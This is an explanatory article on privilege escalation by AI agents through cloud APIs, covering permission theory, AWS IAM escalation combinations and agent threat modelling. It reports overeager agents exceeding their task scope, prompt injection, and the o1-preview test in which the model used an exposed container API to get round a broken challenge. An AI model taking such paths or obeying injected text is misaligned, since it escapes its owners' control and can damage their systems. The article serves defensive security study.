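# Privilege escalation through infrastructure APIs available to AI agents

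## Infrastructure APIs, agents and the meaning of privilege escalation

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining an ability that a system's owner did not intend to grant. The classic example is an ordinary user of a shared computer who becomes its administrator. The term now also covers AI agents that operate cloud infrastructure. An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it choose and carry out actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user states a task in ordinary language and the model works towards it by calling tools in a loop.

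Cloud platforms rent out servers, networks and storage, which customers manage through infrastructure APIs. Software uses these programming interfaces to create, change or delete computing resources, including permissions. For example, an API call can start a server or change who is allowed to start one. An agent with broad enough access can therefore change the limits on its own actions.

Under the long-standing security principle of least privilege, each program should hold only the permissions its job needs. Any permission beyond what the current task requires is excess privilege. The principle is easier to apply to a conventional program, whose job stays the same from day to day, than to an agent, whose job changes with every request.

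### One request, from the user to the server

Suppose an engineer types "deploy this service" to an agent. The service is a small web program, and deploying it means starting it on a server where its users can reach it.

The model receives the request along with other text, such as the service's code and descriptions of the available tools. It outputs text, some of which names a tool and the arguments to pass to it. The tool, an ordinary program, turns that output into an API call, so the model never calls the API directly. Some agents use a general command line for this. Others use a tool server, often one that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, runs several such servers. AWS wrote in March 2026 that an agent can call more than 15,000 different AWS APIs through one of them.

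The tool may run directly on the engineer's laptop, in a container (an isolated group of processes that shares its host's operating-system kernel) or in a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which hardware support separates from the host). A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and devices a program can reach, and egress is the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. A call to an infrastructure API is egress, so the sandbox can block it or let it out, but it can't control what the call does once it reaches the API.

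An API call includes a credential, a key or token that proves to the API which identity is calling. That identity is often a role, meaning an identity with a set of permissions that a program or person can act under. An agent on an engineer's laptop commonly uses the engineer's own access. AWS says its tool server "uses your credentials", and the server needs the same permissions as a direct call would. An agent that runs in the cloud usually has an execution role, which the platform gives to a running agent or function. The agent can get that role's credentials from a metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine where programs on the machine can obtain its credentials.

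Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this kind of access ambient authority. It is available in the agent's environment, and any command the agent runs can use it, whether or not anyone intended it for the current task.

The call then reaches the control plane, the part of a cloud or cluster that receives infrastructure API calls, checks permission and carries them out. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, a call passes through three stages. Authentication identifies the user or program making the call. Authorization decides whether that caller may perform this action on this object. Admission control can inspect what the caller wants to create, and can alter or reject it. If the call passes all three stages, the control plane writes the new object into its store and the cluster starts the service. Admission control does not apply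 to calls that only read, so authorization alone decides whether a caller may read a stored password.

### What the permission check compares

Both platforms use a short list of facts to decide whether to allow a request. Kubernetes uses the caller's username, the action and the affected object. The AWS permission system is called Identity and Access Management (IAM). AWS's *How IAM works* lists the principal (the person or program behind the call and the role it acts under), the action, the resource, data about that resource, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. A request is denied unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides every allowance.

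AWS's *Processing the request context* gives an example policy that lets callers create one particular storage bucket if they have a tag for department 123. The policy does not cover requests to delete the bucket, or callers whose tag is 321 or who have no tag.

The request has no field for the reason behind the call. An agent might request a new server because the engineer wanted one, or request the same server because it followed an instruction on a web page. The control plane receives the same principal, action and resource in both cases, so it will approve both calls or refuse both. An administrator can match permissions more closely to a purpose by issuing a temporary session with narrower permissions for a single job, but must know beforehand what the job needs.

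Cloud providers have begun to record more about the caller. AWS's managed tool servers add a marker to every call they pass on, so that a policy can, for instance, let agents read storage but not delete from it. Calls that bypass these servers don't get the marker, so when an agent uses the command line on an engineer's laptop, its calls look, by default, just like the engineer's. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, distinguishes the two with a purpose-built identity service that writes the agent's name and session number into the cloud's log. Steele describes the detection as best-effort, since an agent trying to hide could evade it.

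In December 2026 AWS previewed a separate identity for each agent. Several programs had often shared one role, but each will be able to get its own short-lived credentials, some valid for at most an hour, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. That should make it easier to find out which agent deleted a database. But an agent that has its own identity and a broad role can still do everything that role allows, as KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out.

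### Three things that go by the same name

Writers on agents use "privilege escalation" for at least three different events, and the permission check behaves differently in each.

The oldest form of privilege escalation is breaking a control through a flaw. A user of a Linux machine might exploit a kernel bug to become administrator or get into another user's files. In the deployment example, a program inside the container would use a defect in the container software to reach the host. In both cases the control exists but fails, so the remedy is to repair it.

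Permissions that are each reasonable for an agent that deploys software can also escalate its privileges when combined. Suppose the agent can edit the scripts that build a service and start the pipeline that runs them. The pipeline has credentials for the production systems, and the agent has none. With both permissions, the agent can control what the far more powerful pipeline does. This makes the pipeline a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. Goel describes this arrangement and notes that sandboxing the agent does not prevent it, because the pipeline runs outside the sandbox.

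*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a sequence of tool calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ by an agent in which the system authorizes every call, but their combined effect exceeds the scope that the owner intended. A check that evaluates one call at a time will pass the whole sequence, even if nothing in the system has a bug. The remedy has to consider permissions together. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that AWS's Greenlight service, in preview since December 2026, checks for combinations of access that could lead to unintended actions.

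In the third event, the agent deploys the service, notices an old server that appears idle, and deletes it. This requires neither a flaw nor a combination, because the agent's role already permits deletions. The agent has exceeded its task but not its permissions, so this is not privilege escalation in the classic sense.

Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat such behaviour as an authorization problem distinct from prompt injection and sandbox escape. They gave coding agents harmless tasks and audited the tool calls for actions the task did not require, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting configuration that the user never mentioned. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the study covered 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs, across four agent products and six underlying models.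 Products that continue without asking exceeded the scope of their tasks substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks first.

*SNARE* (2026), which builds on that work, found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of its harmless tasks. Its scenarios are designed to draw out this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Both benchmarks show that agents overstep without any attacker, but they test coding agents with a shell and a file system and do not measure how often agents overstep on a cloud's control plane.

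### Escalation measured against the task

A definition that covers the idle server has to refer to the task. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, supplied one in January 2026. Let q be the user's request. Let T_q be the minimal set of actions that q requires, where an action is either a tool call or a message to another agent. As the work proceeds, the system passes through states S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, and in each state the agents produce actions. An agent a has escalated in state Sᵢ if it produces there an action τₐ that lies outside the set:

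τₐ ∉ T_q

The arguments of a call are part of the action. If the service needs one server, a call that starts one server belongs to T_q, but the same call with its argument changed to start ten does not.

This definition does not mention permission, so an action can be an escalation even if the control plane approves it, as with the deleted server. The definition is also very strict, because under it an agent that reads one more log file than it needed to counts as having escalated its privileges.

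The definition can also miss privilege escalation. In one of Ji and colleagues' test cases, a guest tries to get a household agent to open the front door, which guests have no right to do. Because the guest's request requires opening the door, the definition flags the act only if q stands for the request of somebody entitled to make it. The formula does not define who is entitled, so it needs a separate account of rightful authority.

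The larger problem is that T_q is rarely available when the agent acts. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that an imagined all-knowing judge supplies it. An example from Christodorescu and colleagues shows why no real system has such a judge. A user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. So far T_q is easy to determine, although it did not exist until the user typed the request.

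Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent opens it and finds that it depends on a second issue. It is unclear whether reading the second issue is part of the minimal set. A helpful colleague would probably read it, but the agent learned of the need from text it found partway through the task, and a stranger may have written that text. More is at stake with "Deploy this service", which is open-ended in the same way because only the service's own files show whether it needs a database, a public address or a password.

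Users could try to avoid the problem by stating the limits in the request. Qu and colleagues tested this on paired scenarios with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It never went out of scope when the prompt spelled out what it had authority to do. When they removed only that declaration, the rate rose to 17.1%. They conclude that the agent had been following the declaration rather than working out the boundary from the task. A written scope evidently helps, but the user, like the judge, must then know T_q in advance.

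Ji and colleagues narrow their problem by assuming that agents escalate privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. This assumption suits their defence, SEAgent, which enforces fixed rules on tool calls, but the results on overeager agents contradict it as a description of how agents behave.

### Why an agent oversteps

Why an agent exceeds its task is a separate question from how it does so, and it is useful to distinguish three causes.

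An attacker may steer the agent, usually through prompt injection, which is text in the agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text directly into a request or plant it in a file, web page or tool output that the agent will read later. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent could not work properly if it were barred from following all instructions it finds during a task, because tool documentation is also outside text and should change what the agent does. Legitimate instructions differ from injected ones in where they come from and how far they shift the task, but agents have poor means of establishing an instruction's origin.

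An agent may exceed its task by mistake. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that wrongly believes a shared resource exists only for testing. If the agent had been right, its action would have been within the task.

An agent may also have the facts right but exceed its authority in pursuit of its goal. For example, after the control plane rejects its request to create a server, the agent may find a colleague's credential in a file and try again with that. This category includes overeager behaviour and the more worrying possibility of a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic lists the two separately and reported in the same post that it did not then see the second in practice.

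A small experiment by Goel shows two of these causes in one agent. Goel gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection. In one scenario, which involved no attacker, the agent used the command line in 40% of runs when a simple file tool would have been enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this behavior as over-privileged tool selection. In another scenario, instructions planted in a file succeeded in 90% of runs. The other two scenarios involved secrets in the agent's environment and a pipeline script that leaked them, and the agent went out of scope in every run. The exact percentages mean little because each scenario was run only ten times and was designed to expose the weakness, but none of the four outcomes required a software flaw.

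The control plane cannot distinguish the causes, because each may produce the same API call. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. Filtering hostile text from the agent's input does not prevent mistakes, and clearer instructions from the user do little against an attacker. A missing permission blocks the call whatever the cause, unless the agent's other permissions together give it the same access.

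## 1975 to 2024: how permissions combine into greater ones

Withholding a permission protects a system only if the caller can't get the same access another way. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s, when many people had begun to share one large computer, and their results apply to AI agents with little change.

### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, including least privilege, which they applied to both users and programs. The main benefit they named was that it limits the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle suits an agent that has misunderstood its task as well as one under attack. It also gives privileged programs fewer chances to interact in unplanned ways, and leaves investigators fewer programs to check if someone misuses a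 privilege.

Today's clouds show two of the other principles, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, as AWS does. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review.

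They also saw that a list of current permissions doesn't show everything someone can do. Their example is whether a user named O'Hara could in any way access file X. A reviewer has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. The same question arises for an agent whose policy lets it edit policies but not read a database.

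### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave the O'Hara question a mathematical form. Its model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. The cell P[s, o] contains the rights subject s has over object o. Subjects also count as objects, so one program can have rights over another.

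Programs change the table through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of simple operations. The six possible operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object.

In one example, a program called Sam runs a command that creates a file called Data. The command adds a column for the file and enters the right "own" in Sam's row. A second command lets the owner of a file give other programs the right to read it, and Sam uses it to let a program called Joe read Data.

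A command leaks a right r if it adds r to a cell that did not already contain it. The starting table is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands ends in such a leak, and safe otherwise. By this definition, Sam's gift to Joe is a leak, although Sam intended it. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. Any remaining leak is one that untrusted subjects can cause by themselves.

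They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every protection system and every starting table. They did this by building a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that theorists use to define what is computable. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of states.

The simulation uses one subject for each tape cell the machine has visited. Each subject owns the next one, which puts them in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and one extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each of the machine's moves has a command that checks for the old state and symbol and replaces them with the new ones. When the machine moves onto a cell it has not visited before, the command also creates a new subject.

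At most one command applies at any time, so the table simulates the machine step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. Harrison and colleagues add that safety can be undecidable even for a single fixed protection system, if it simulates a universal Turing machine (one that can run any other).

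The result does not rule out an answer for a particular system or a restricted class of systems. In one such class, every command carries out only a single operation. Harrison and colleagues argued that a leak in such a system, if there is one, must be possible within a limited number of steps. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deletions seem to contribute nothing. And because no command can both create an object and give anyone rights over it, one new subject can stand in for any number of new objects. The shortest sequence that leads to a leak then consists almost entirely of entering new rights into cells, and it has at most

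g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

steps, where g is the number of kinds of right and |S₀| and |O₀| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. A program can therefore try every sequence up to that length.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that this proof wrongly assumes that rights in such systems only accumulate, and they published a corrected version. The class is still too narrow to be of much practical use. It excludes even Sam's first step, because creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

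Another restriction is to forbid the creation of new subjects and objects. Only finitely many tables are then possible, so a program can in principle search them all. The problem is still complete for polynomial space, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known general method can take impractically long. This case is relevant to real clouds because providers limit how many roles and machines a customer can create, which makes the question decidable.

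Safety is far easier to decide for some systems. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one such system in 1976. An algorithm can decide its safety in time proportional to the system's size. Designers can therefore give up some flexibility to make their rules simple enough to check.

Harrison and colleagues also point out an asymmetry between attack and defence. You can prove a system unsafe by listing the commands that lead to the leak, and in the one-operation class that list is short. A proof of safety has to cover every possible sequence of commands, and they thought that probably no general method can guarantee short proofs of safety.

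### The confused deputy

The access matrix records who has which rights, but not on whose behalf a program uses them. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler wrote to a statistics file in the same directory to record which language features people used, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

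The directory also contained the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler did not need to change it. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for a given file.

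Hardy explains why the obvious remedy, having the compiler check the file name, doesn't work well. Users have good reasons to send output to other directories. The system directory had no name when the programmers wrote the output code, and some people may legitimately write there. A list of forbidden files would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when somebody else gave the compiler its licence.

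Tymshare then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and things other than files also needed protecting.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. The compiler has a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes the compiler another for the output file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one on, so the compiler never needs to check the output file's name.

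Most infrastructure APIs work more like Tymshare's system. The caller names a resource, and the control plane separately checks whether the caller's role may use it. Suppose an agent reads a storage bucket's name on a web page and opens the bucket with its execution role. The name came from the web page and the authority from the agent's owner, just as the compiler's file name and licence came from different people. Capabilities would limit which buckets the agent could open, but an agent that holds several could still be tricked into using the wrong one.

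### Four ways to reach a stronger role

On cloud platforms, these old problems take the form of specific combinations of permissions. In 2018 Spencer Gietzen described 21 of them in Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, building on work by the security company CyberArk on "shadow admins". Each may let someone who controls an account with limited permissions gain greater ones, in many cases those of a full administrator, without needing a software bug.

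The list has kept growing, and Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of 65 such combinations. Most of them, and most of Gietzen's, belong to a few classes.

In the most direct method, used in nine of Gietzen's 21 combinations, an identity edits its own permissions. It can rewrite a policy that already applies to it, attach a stronger one, or join a group with more permissions. This is usually possible because a policy's author treated permission management like any other administrative task.

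AWS's main countermeasure is the permissions boundary, a limit that an administrator sets on the permissions an identity can have. An identity that grants itself every permission can still use only those the boundary allows, provided it can't remove the boundary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) mentions that AWS also classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. An administrator can use this classification to keep permissions management away from an agent that only deploys software.

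An identity can also attach a stronger role to a new resource. A new server or function often needs a role, which its creator chooses. A creator who also controls the code that runs there can use it to do whatever the role allows. Six of Gietzen's combinations follow this pattern with different AWS services.

AWS guards against this with a separate permission called PassRole, which lets a caller pass permissions to a service by configuring a resource with a role. An administrator can restrict PassRole to named roles, and each role also has a trust policy that lists who may use it. Without such restrictions, according to Tenable's *Auditing iam:PassRole*, the strongest role the caller can pass is often the only limit on the escalation.

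The check also has to be present in every API call that attaches a role. Shubham Agrawal, an engineer at FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, found that one command in an AWS service for adding and removing servers automatically did not perform the check. This kind of omission violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

A caller who can't attach a role may be able to change code that already runs under one. If a function has a strong role, anyone with permission to replace its code controls what it does with that role, and doesn't need PassRole because the role is already attached. Deploying software often means replacing such code, so an agent that deploys software is likely to have this permission.

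Administrators can limit the permission to named functions, so an agent can update its own service but not the function that manages accounts. AWS also offers code signing for functions, which rejects new code without a signature from an approved publisher. This helps only if the agent can't obtain that signature itself, for instance by sending its code through a pipeline that signs everything.

A program can obtain credentials from the metadata service, which Praetorian's *Privilege Escalation in AWS with PassRole Attacks* (2018) describes as the default source of credentials for AWS machines. An agent that can run commands on such a machine can therefore usually act under the machine's role.

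An outsider can sometimes reach the service by tricking a program on the machine into fetching an address. An attacker did this to the bank Capital One in 2019 and obtained credentials for a role that had access to far more storage than it needed.

AWS responded with a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to open a session before it can request credentials. This blocks many of the tricks that outsiders use, but a program that runs freely on the machine can still open a session. For an agent, the better measures are to block its access to the service or to give the machine a role with few permissions. Rhino Security Labs notes that AWS also raises an alert when someone uses a machine's credentials elsewhere, but this doesn't catch an agent that uses them on the machine.

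Some known combinations don't fit these four classes. Three of Gietzen's combinations create or reset another user's login details, and one changes who may act under a role. Datadog Security Labs also considered a class for permissions that only read information, because programmers sometimes leave passwords in a function's settings, but it had not added any examples when the catalogue appeared.

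### Reachable roles as a graph

Each of these methods either gives an identity new permissions directly or lets it act as a stronger identity. A graph can represent the second kind of step. Each role is a point, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from role u to role v if u can come to act as v. For instance, u may be able to change code that runs under v, or start a machine that has v attached.

Let P(v) be the set of permissions that role v has, and let R(u) be the set of roles that can be reached from u by following edges, including u itself. The effective privilege of u is the union of the permissions of all those roles:

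E(u) = ⋃ P(v), for all v in R(u)

An agent's role might have 5 permissions, one of which lets the agent replace the code of a function that runs regularly. The function's role has 12 permissions that the agent's role lacks. Two of these let the function start machines and attach an administrator role to them, and the administrator role has all N permissions in the account.

| Edges in the graph | Roles the agent can reach | The agent's effective privilege |
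|---|---|---|
| None | Agent | 5 |
| Agent to function | Agent, function | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| Agent to function, function to administrator | Agent, function, administrator | N |
| Function to administrator removed | Agent, function | 17 |
| Agent to function removed instead | Agent | 5 |

The total in the third row is N rather than N + 17 because it is a union, and the administrator role already includes the other 17 permissions. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own policy sees five modest permissions in every row.

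Removing either edge keeps the agent from reaching the administrator role. Removing the edge from the agent to the function also limits the agent to its own 5 permissions, but it can then no longer deploy code to that function, which may be its job. The function still has a path to the administrator role, and anyone else who can change its code can use that path. Removing the edge from the function to the administrator role closes the path for everyone and lets the agent keep doing its job, but the agent's effective privilege remains 17, more than three times the 5 permissions in its policy.

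The administrator often has an option between these extremes. If the function needs to start machines, it can attach a role made for that purpose. If that role has 3 further permissions, the agent's effective privilege will be 20.

The edge has to be deleted before the agent uses the path. Once the agent can act as an administrator, it can create new identities and edges, and deleting the old edge won't remove them.

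On a fixed graph, a program can compute R(u) quickly by following each edge once. Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate* applies this idea to AWS. It uses another tool, PMapper, to find users and roles that could escalate their privileges, then writes policies that remove the risk.

### Why real graphs are harder

This quick computation does not contradict the undecidability result, because nobody creates roles or edits permissions in the simple model, so the graph stays the same while the agent moves through it. A real control plane allows both. The 1976 theorem does not establish whether a particular cloud's rules are complex enough to be undecidable, but even if they are not, a real account is considerably harder to analyse than the worked example.

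Many permissions have conditions, so an edge in a permission graph may exist only in some circumstances. A policy may allow a role to start machines only from the company's network, or only with a certain tag. If the agent can also edit tags, it may be able to meet the tag condition itself, which makes an apparently harmless permission part of the path to greater privileges.

In the simple model, an agent's privileges are the union of what its policies grant, so another policy can only add privilege. On AWS, a policy can also take privilege away through an explicit denial. A tool that looks for escalation paths must account for these denials, or it will report paths that don't work, and it must also check whether the agent can reach a role that can remove them.

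Many edges need several permissions at once. The function in the example needs permission both to start a machine and to attach the administrator role. The permissions can also belong to different identities. One role may be able to replace a function's code while another can run it, and an agent that can act as both can complete the step. A correct model has to draw an edge from a group of permissions to a role, instead of from one role to another. If there are no denials, a program can still solve this version by repeatedly adding whatever becomes reachable until nothing changes.

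An edge may also depend on what exists in the account. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of permission to replace a function's code. If the account has no functions, the permission is useless. If the functions have no roles, the caller can run code but gains no new permissions in the cloud. If the roles are weak, the caller gains some permissions but doesn't become an administrator. And if nothing else runs the function, the caller also needs permission to run it. A safe account can therefore become unsafe when a colleague deploys a new function.

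The hardest problem may be that nobody has a full list of the permission combinations that allow escalation. In 2021, four open-source tools each found between 14 and 22 of the 31 combinations in a test collection. By December 2025, Datadog Security Labs had catalogued 65 combinations, including 27 (42%) that none of the open-source tools it examined could detect. New cloud services keep adding more. A clean report shows only that the tool found none of the escalation paths it recognizes, so it doesn't prove that an environment is safe.

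### How much permission goes unused

Least privilege would make these graphs sparse, but measurements suggest that few organizations come close to it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which found that 99.8% were over-privileged.

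A rarely used permission may still be necessary, since a program may need it only in emergencies. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, avoided this problem by examining the code of AWS Lambda applications instead of their activity. AWS Lambda is a service that runs small functions on demand. Their program, PrivLess, finds the calls to cloud services in the source code, works out which permissions those calls need, and compares them with the permissions the developers granted.

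The PrivLess study analysed 789 open-source applications with 1,293 functions. Of the applications, 376 (47.7%) had more permissions than PrivLess found necessary. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. Together the applications had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, so developers could in theory have removed 99.65% of the permissions granted.

That last figure reflects wildcards more than typical applications. A wildcard is a pattern in a policy that grants many actions at once, such as everything a storage service can do. The 184 applications that used wildcards for actions averaged about 2,878 permissions, compared with about 15 for the rest, and accounted for roughly 98% of all the permissions in the study. Seven applications had the broadest possible policy, which allows every action on every resource.

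A less obvious cause of excess privilege is that developers tend to write one policy for a whole application. In 88.6% of the applications, all functions shared the same permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a task manager whose five functions share six permissions. Each function needs only one, yet the function that lists tasks can also delete them. An agent allowed to change even one of the five functions gets all six permissions.

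Yeboah-Duako and Datta also report that 18.8% of applications had privilege escalation permissions they did not need. This figure is uncertain, because the paper gives the count as 93 applications, which is 11.8% of 789. They sorted permissions by keyword, so an application counted here has a permission that can form part of an escalation path, but may not have a complete path to a stronger role. Twelve applications had permissions that could disable logs or alarms, and none of the twelve needed them.

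PrivLess can overstate excess permissions because it misses calls made through some third-party libraries and counts the permissions they need as unnecessary. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested reduced policies on several applications with 31 functions in total. In a local imitation of AWS, 29 functions behaved as before, and they attributed only one failure to a missing permission. On AWS itself, deployment problems prevented them from testing many functions.

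The sample consists of published code, so companies' private systems may be better or worse. It also covers ordinary applications rather than agents, although researchers found similarly permissive default roles on agent platforms in 2025 and 2026. Ordinary applications matter here because an agent with a narrow role can still gain the excess privileges of any function whose code it is allowed to change.

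### An exposed management API in 2024

Before 2024, people who discussed such paths usually assumed that a human attacker would look for them. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published in September 2024, describes a language model that found one during a test without anyone pointing it out.

The model was an early version of o1-preview that had not yet had the released version's additional safety training. OpenAI was testing its hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant must find a secret piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. In this challenge, that system was supposed to run in a container on the same network, but a bug in the test setup kept the container from starting, so the challenge could not be solved as intended.

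When the model could not connect to its target, it examined the network to find out why. It found that OpenAI had mistakenly left it access to the API that managed the containers on the host machine. The model used this API to find the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy configured to reveal the secret text, which completed the challenge.

In the graph, the mistake had created an edge from the AI model's container to the program that controlled all the containers on the host. The model didn't have to break any software to use that edge. It was pursuing the goal that OpenAI had given it, not instructions planted by an attacker.

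OpenAI calls the behaviour benign and similar to the troubleshooting it expects models to do. It also writes that the case reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. Here the model gained access to the host because its original route to the goal was closed.

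Both descriptions seem fair. The task was to break into something, so it is unsurprising that the model looked for weaknesses, and the challenge did not say which systems were off limits. But no permitted actions could have completed the challenge, and the model went beyond the intended target instead of reporting that it was broken. OpenAI says its test setup did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security and remained secure throughout.

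The card describes a single attempt and does not report how often this happened. In the *o1 System Card*, published in December 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had not seen the finished model take such unintended shortcuts on its cybersecurity tasks. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could still comfortably escape from containers through exposed management interfaces of this kind when told to try.

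## MAESTRO and its infrastructure layer, from 2025

OpenAI learned of its exposed management API because a model used it. Security teams prefer to find such openings earlier through threat modelling, in which they map a system's parts and connections, list what could go wrong, and decide which defences to build. In February 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposed a form of threat modelling for AI agents called MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Ken Huang co-chairs AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance.

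### What Huang found missing in older methods

STRIDE, Microsoft's classic threat-modelling method, is named after six categories of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst who applies it to an agent will therefore already consider privilege escalation.

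Huang objected that STRIDE gives no guidance on attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and is poorly suited to describing a component that chooses its own actions. It also doesn't explicitly cover how several agents affect one another. Huang found similar gaps in five other methods, including PASTA, which starts from the attacker's perspective, and LINDDUN, which deals with privacy. Huang advised extending these methods rather than abandoning them.

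*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security company Bishop Fox, explains why STRIDE is difficult to apply to agents. STRIDE works well when every part of a system has a fixed role, such as a process, a data store or an outside actor. An agent can have all of these roles at once, because it runs as a process, keeps a memory, and decides what to do next like a person with an account.

For infrastructure, the most important gap on Huang's list is probably unpredictability. An analyst can read a conventional deployment script and list every API call it might make, but for an agent, the analyst can only list the calls its permissions allow, and there may be thousands of them.

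MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each:

1. **Foundation models:** the language model or other AI model at the core of the agent.
2. **Data operations:** the databases, documents and retrieval systems that supply the agent with information.
3. **Agent frameworks:** the software that developers use to build agents.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the cloud or local machines that agents run on.
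5. **Evaluation and observability:** the tests, logs and alerts that people use to follow what agents do.
6. **Security and compliance:** the controls and legal requirements that apply across all the other layers.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** the applications, users and other agents that an agent deals with.

The procedure has six steps. For an agent that deploys web services, an analyst would first assign each part of the system to a layer and write down what the agent can do. The analyst would then go through each layer's list of threats and keep those that apply. Third, the analyst would look for threats that cross layers, such as a poisoned document (layer 2) that leads the agent to change a network (layer 4). The last three steps are to rate each threat by likelihood and impact, to plan defences against the worst ones, and to build those defences and keep the analysis up to date.

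### The six threats at layer 4

Huang gives each layer 4 threat a single sentence. An agent that deploys software can illustrate all six.

*Compromised container images* contain malicious code. An image packages a program with the files it needs, and a container platform starts each container from an image. If someone adds malicious code to the deployment agent's image, every new copy of the agent runs it under the agent's execution role. The usual defence is to accept only signed images from known publishers and to identify each image by a fingerprint of its contents rather than by its name, because anyone who controls a registry can attach an old name to a new image.

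*Orchestration attacks* exploit weaknesses in container-management systems such as Kubernetes. An attacker who controls the cluster can replace the deployment agent with another program or steal its credential. Administrators can reduce the risk by patching known flaws promptly and limiting who may call the cluster's API.

*Infrastructure-as-code manipulation* targets the files in which engineers describe the servers, networks and permissions they want. A tool such as Terraform reads these files and makes the API calls that create what they describe. If an attacker edits the file for the deployment agent's environment to give the agent a broader role, the engineers grant the excess privilege themselves the next time they run Terraform. They can prevent this by reviewing every change to the files and having a program reject changes that break fixed rules.

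*Denial of service* means overwhelming the machines an agent needs. If a company relies on an agent to restart failed services, an attacker who floods the agent's servers can make an outage last longer. Rate limits help, and so does running the agent on separate machines from the services it maintains.

*Resource hijacking* means using someone else's infrastructure for one's own purposes, typically to mine cryptocurrency. The agent slows down and its owner pays the bill. Spending limits and alerts for unusual activity keep the loss small.

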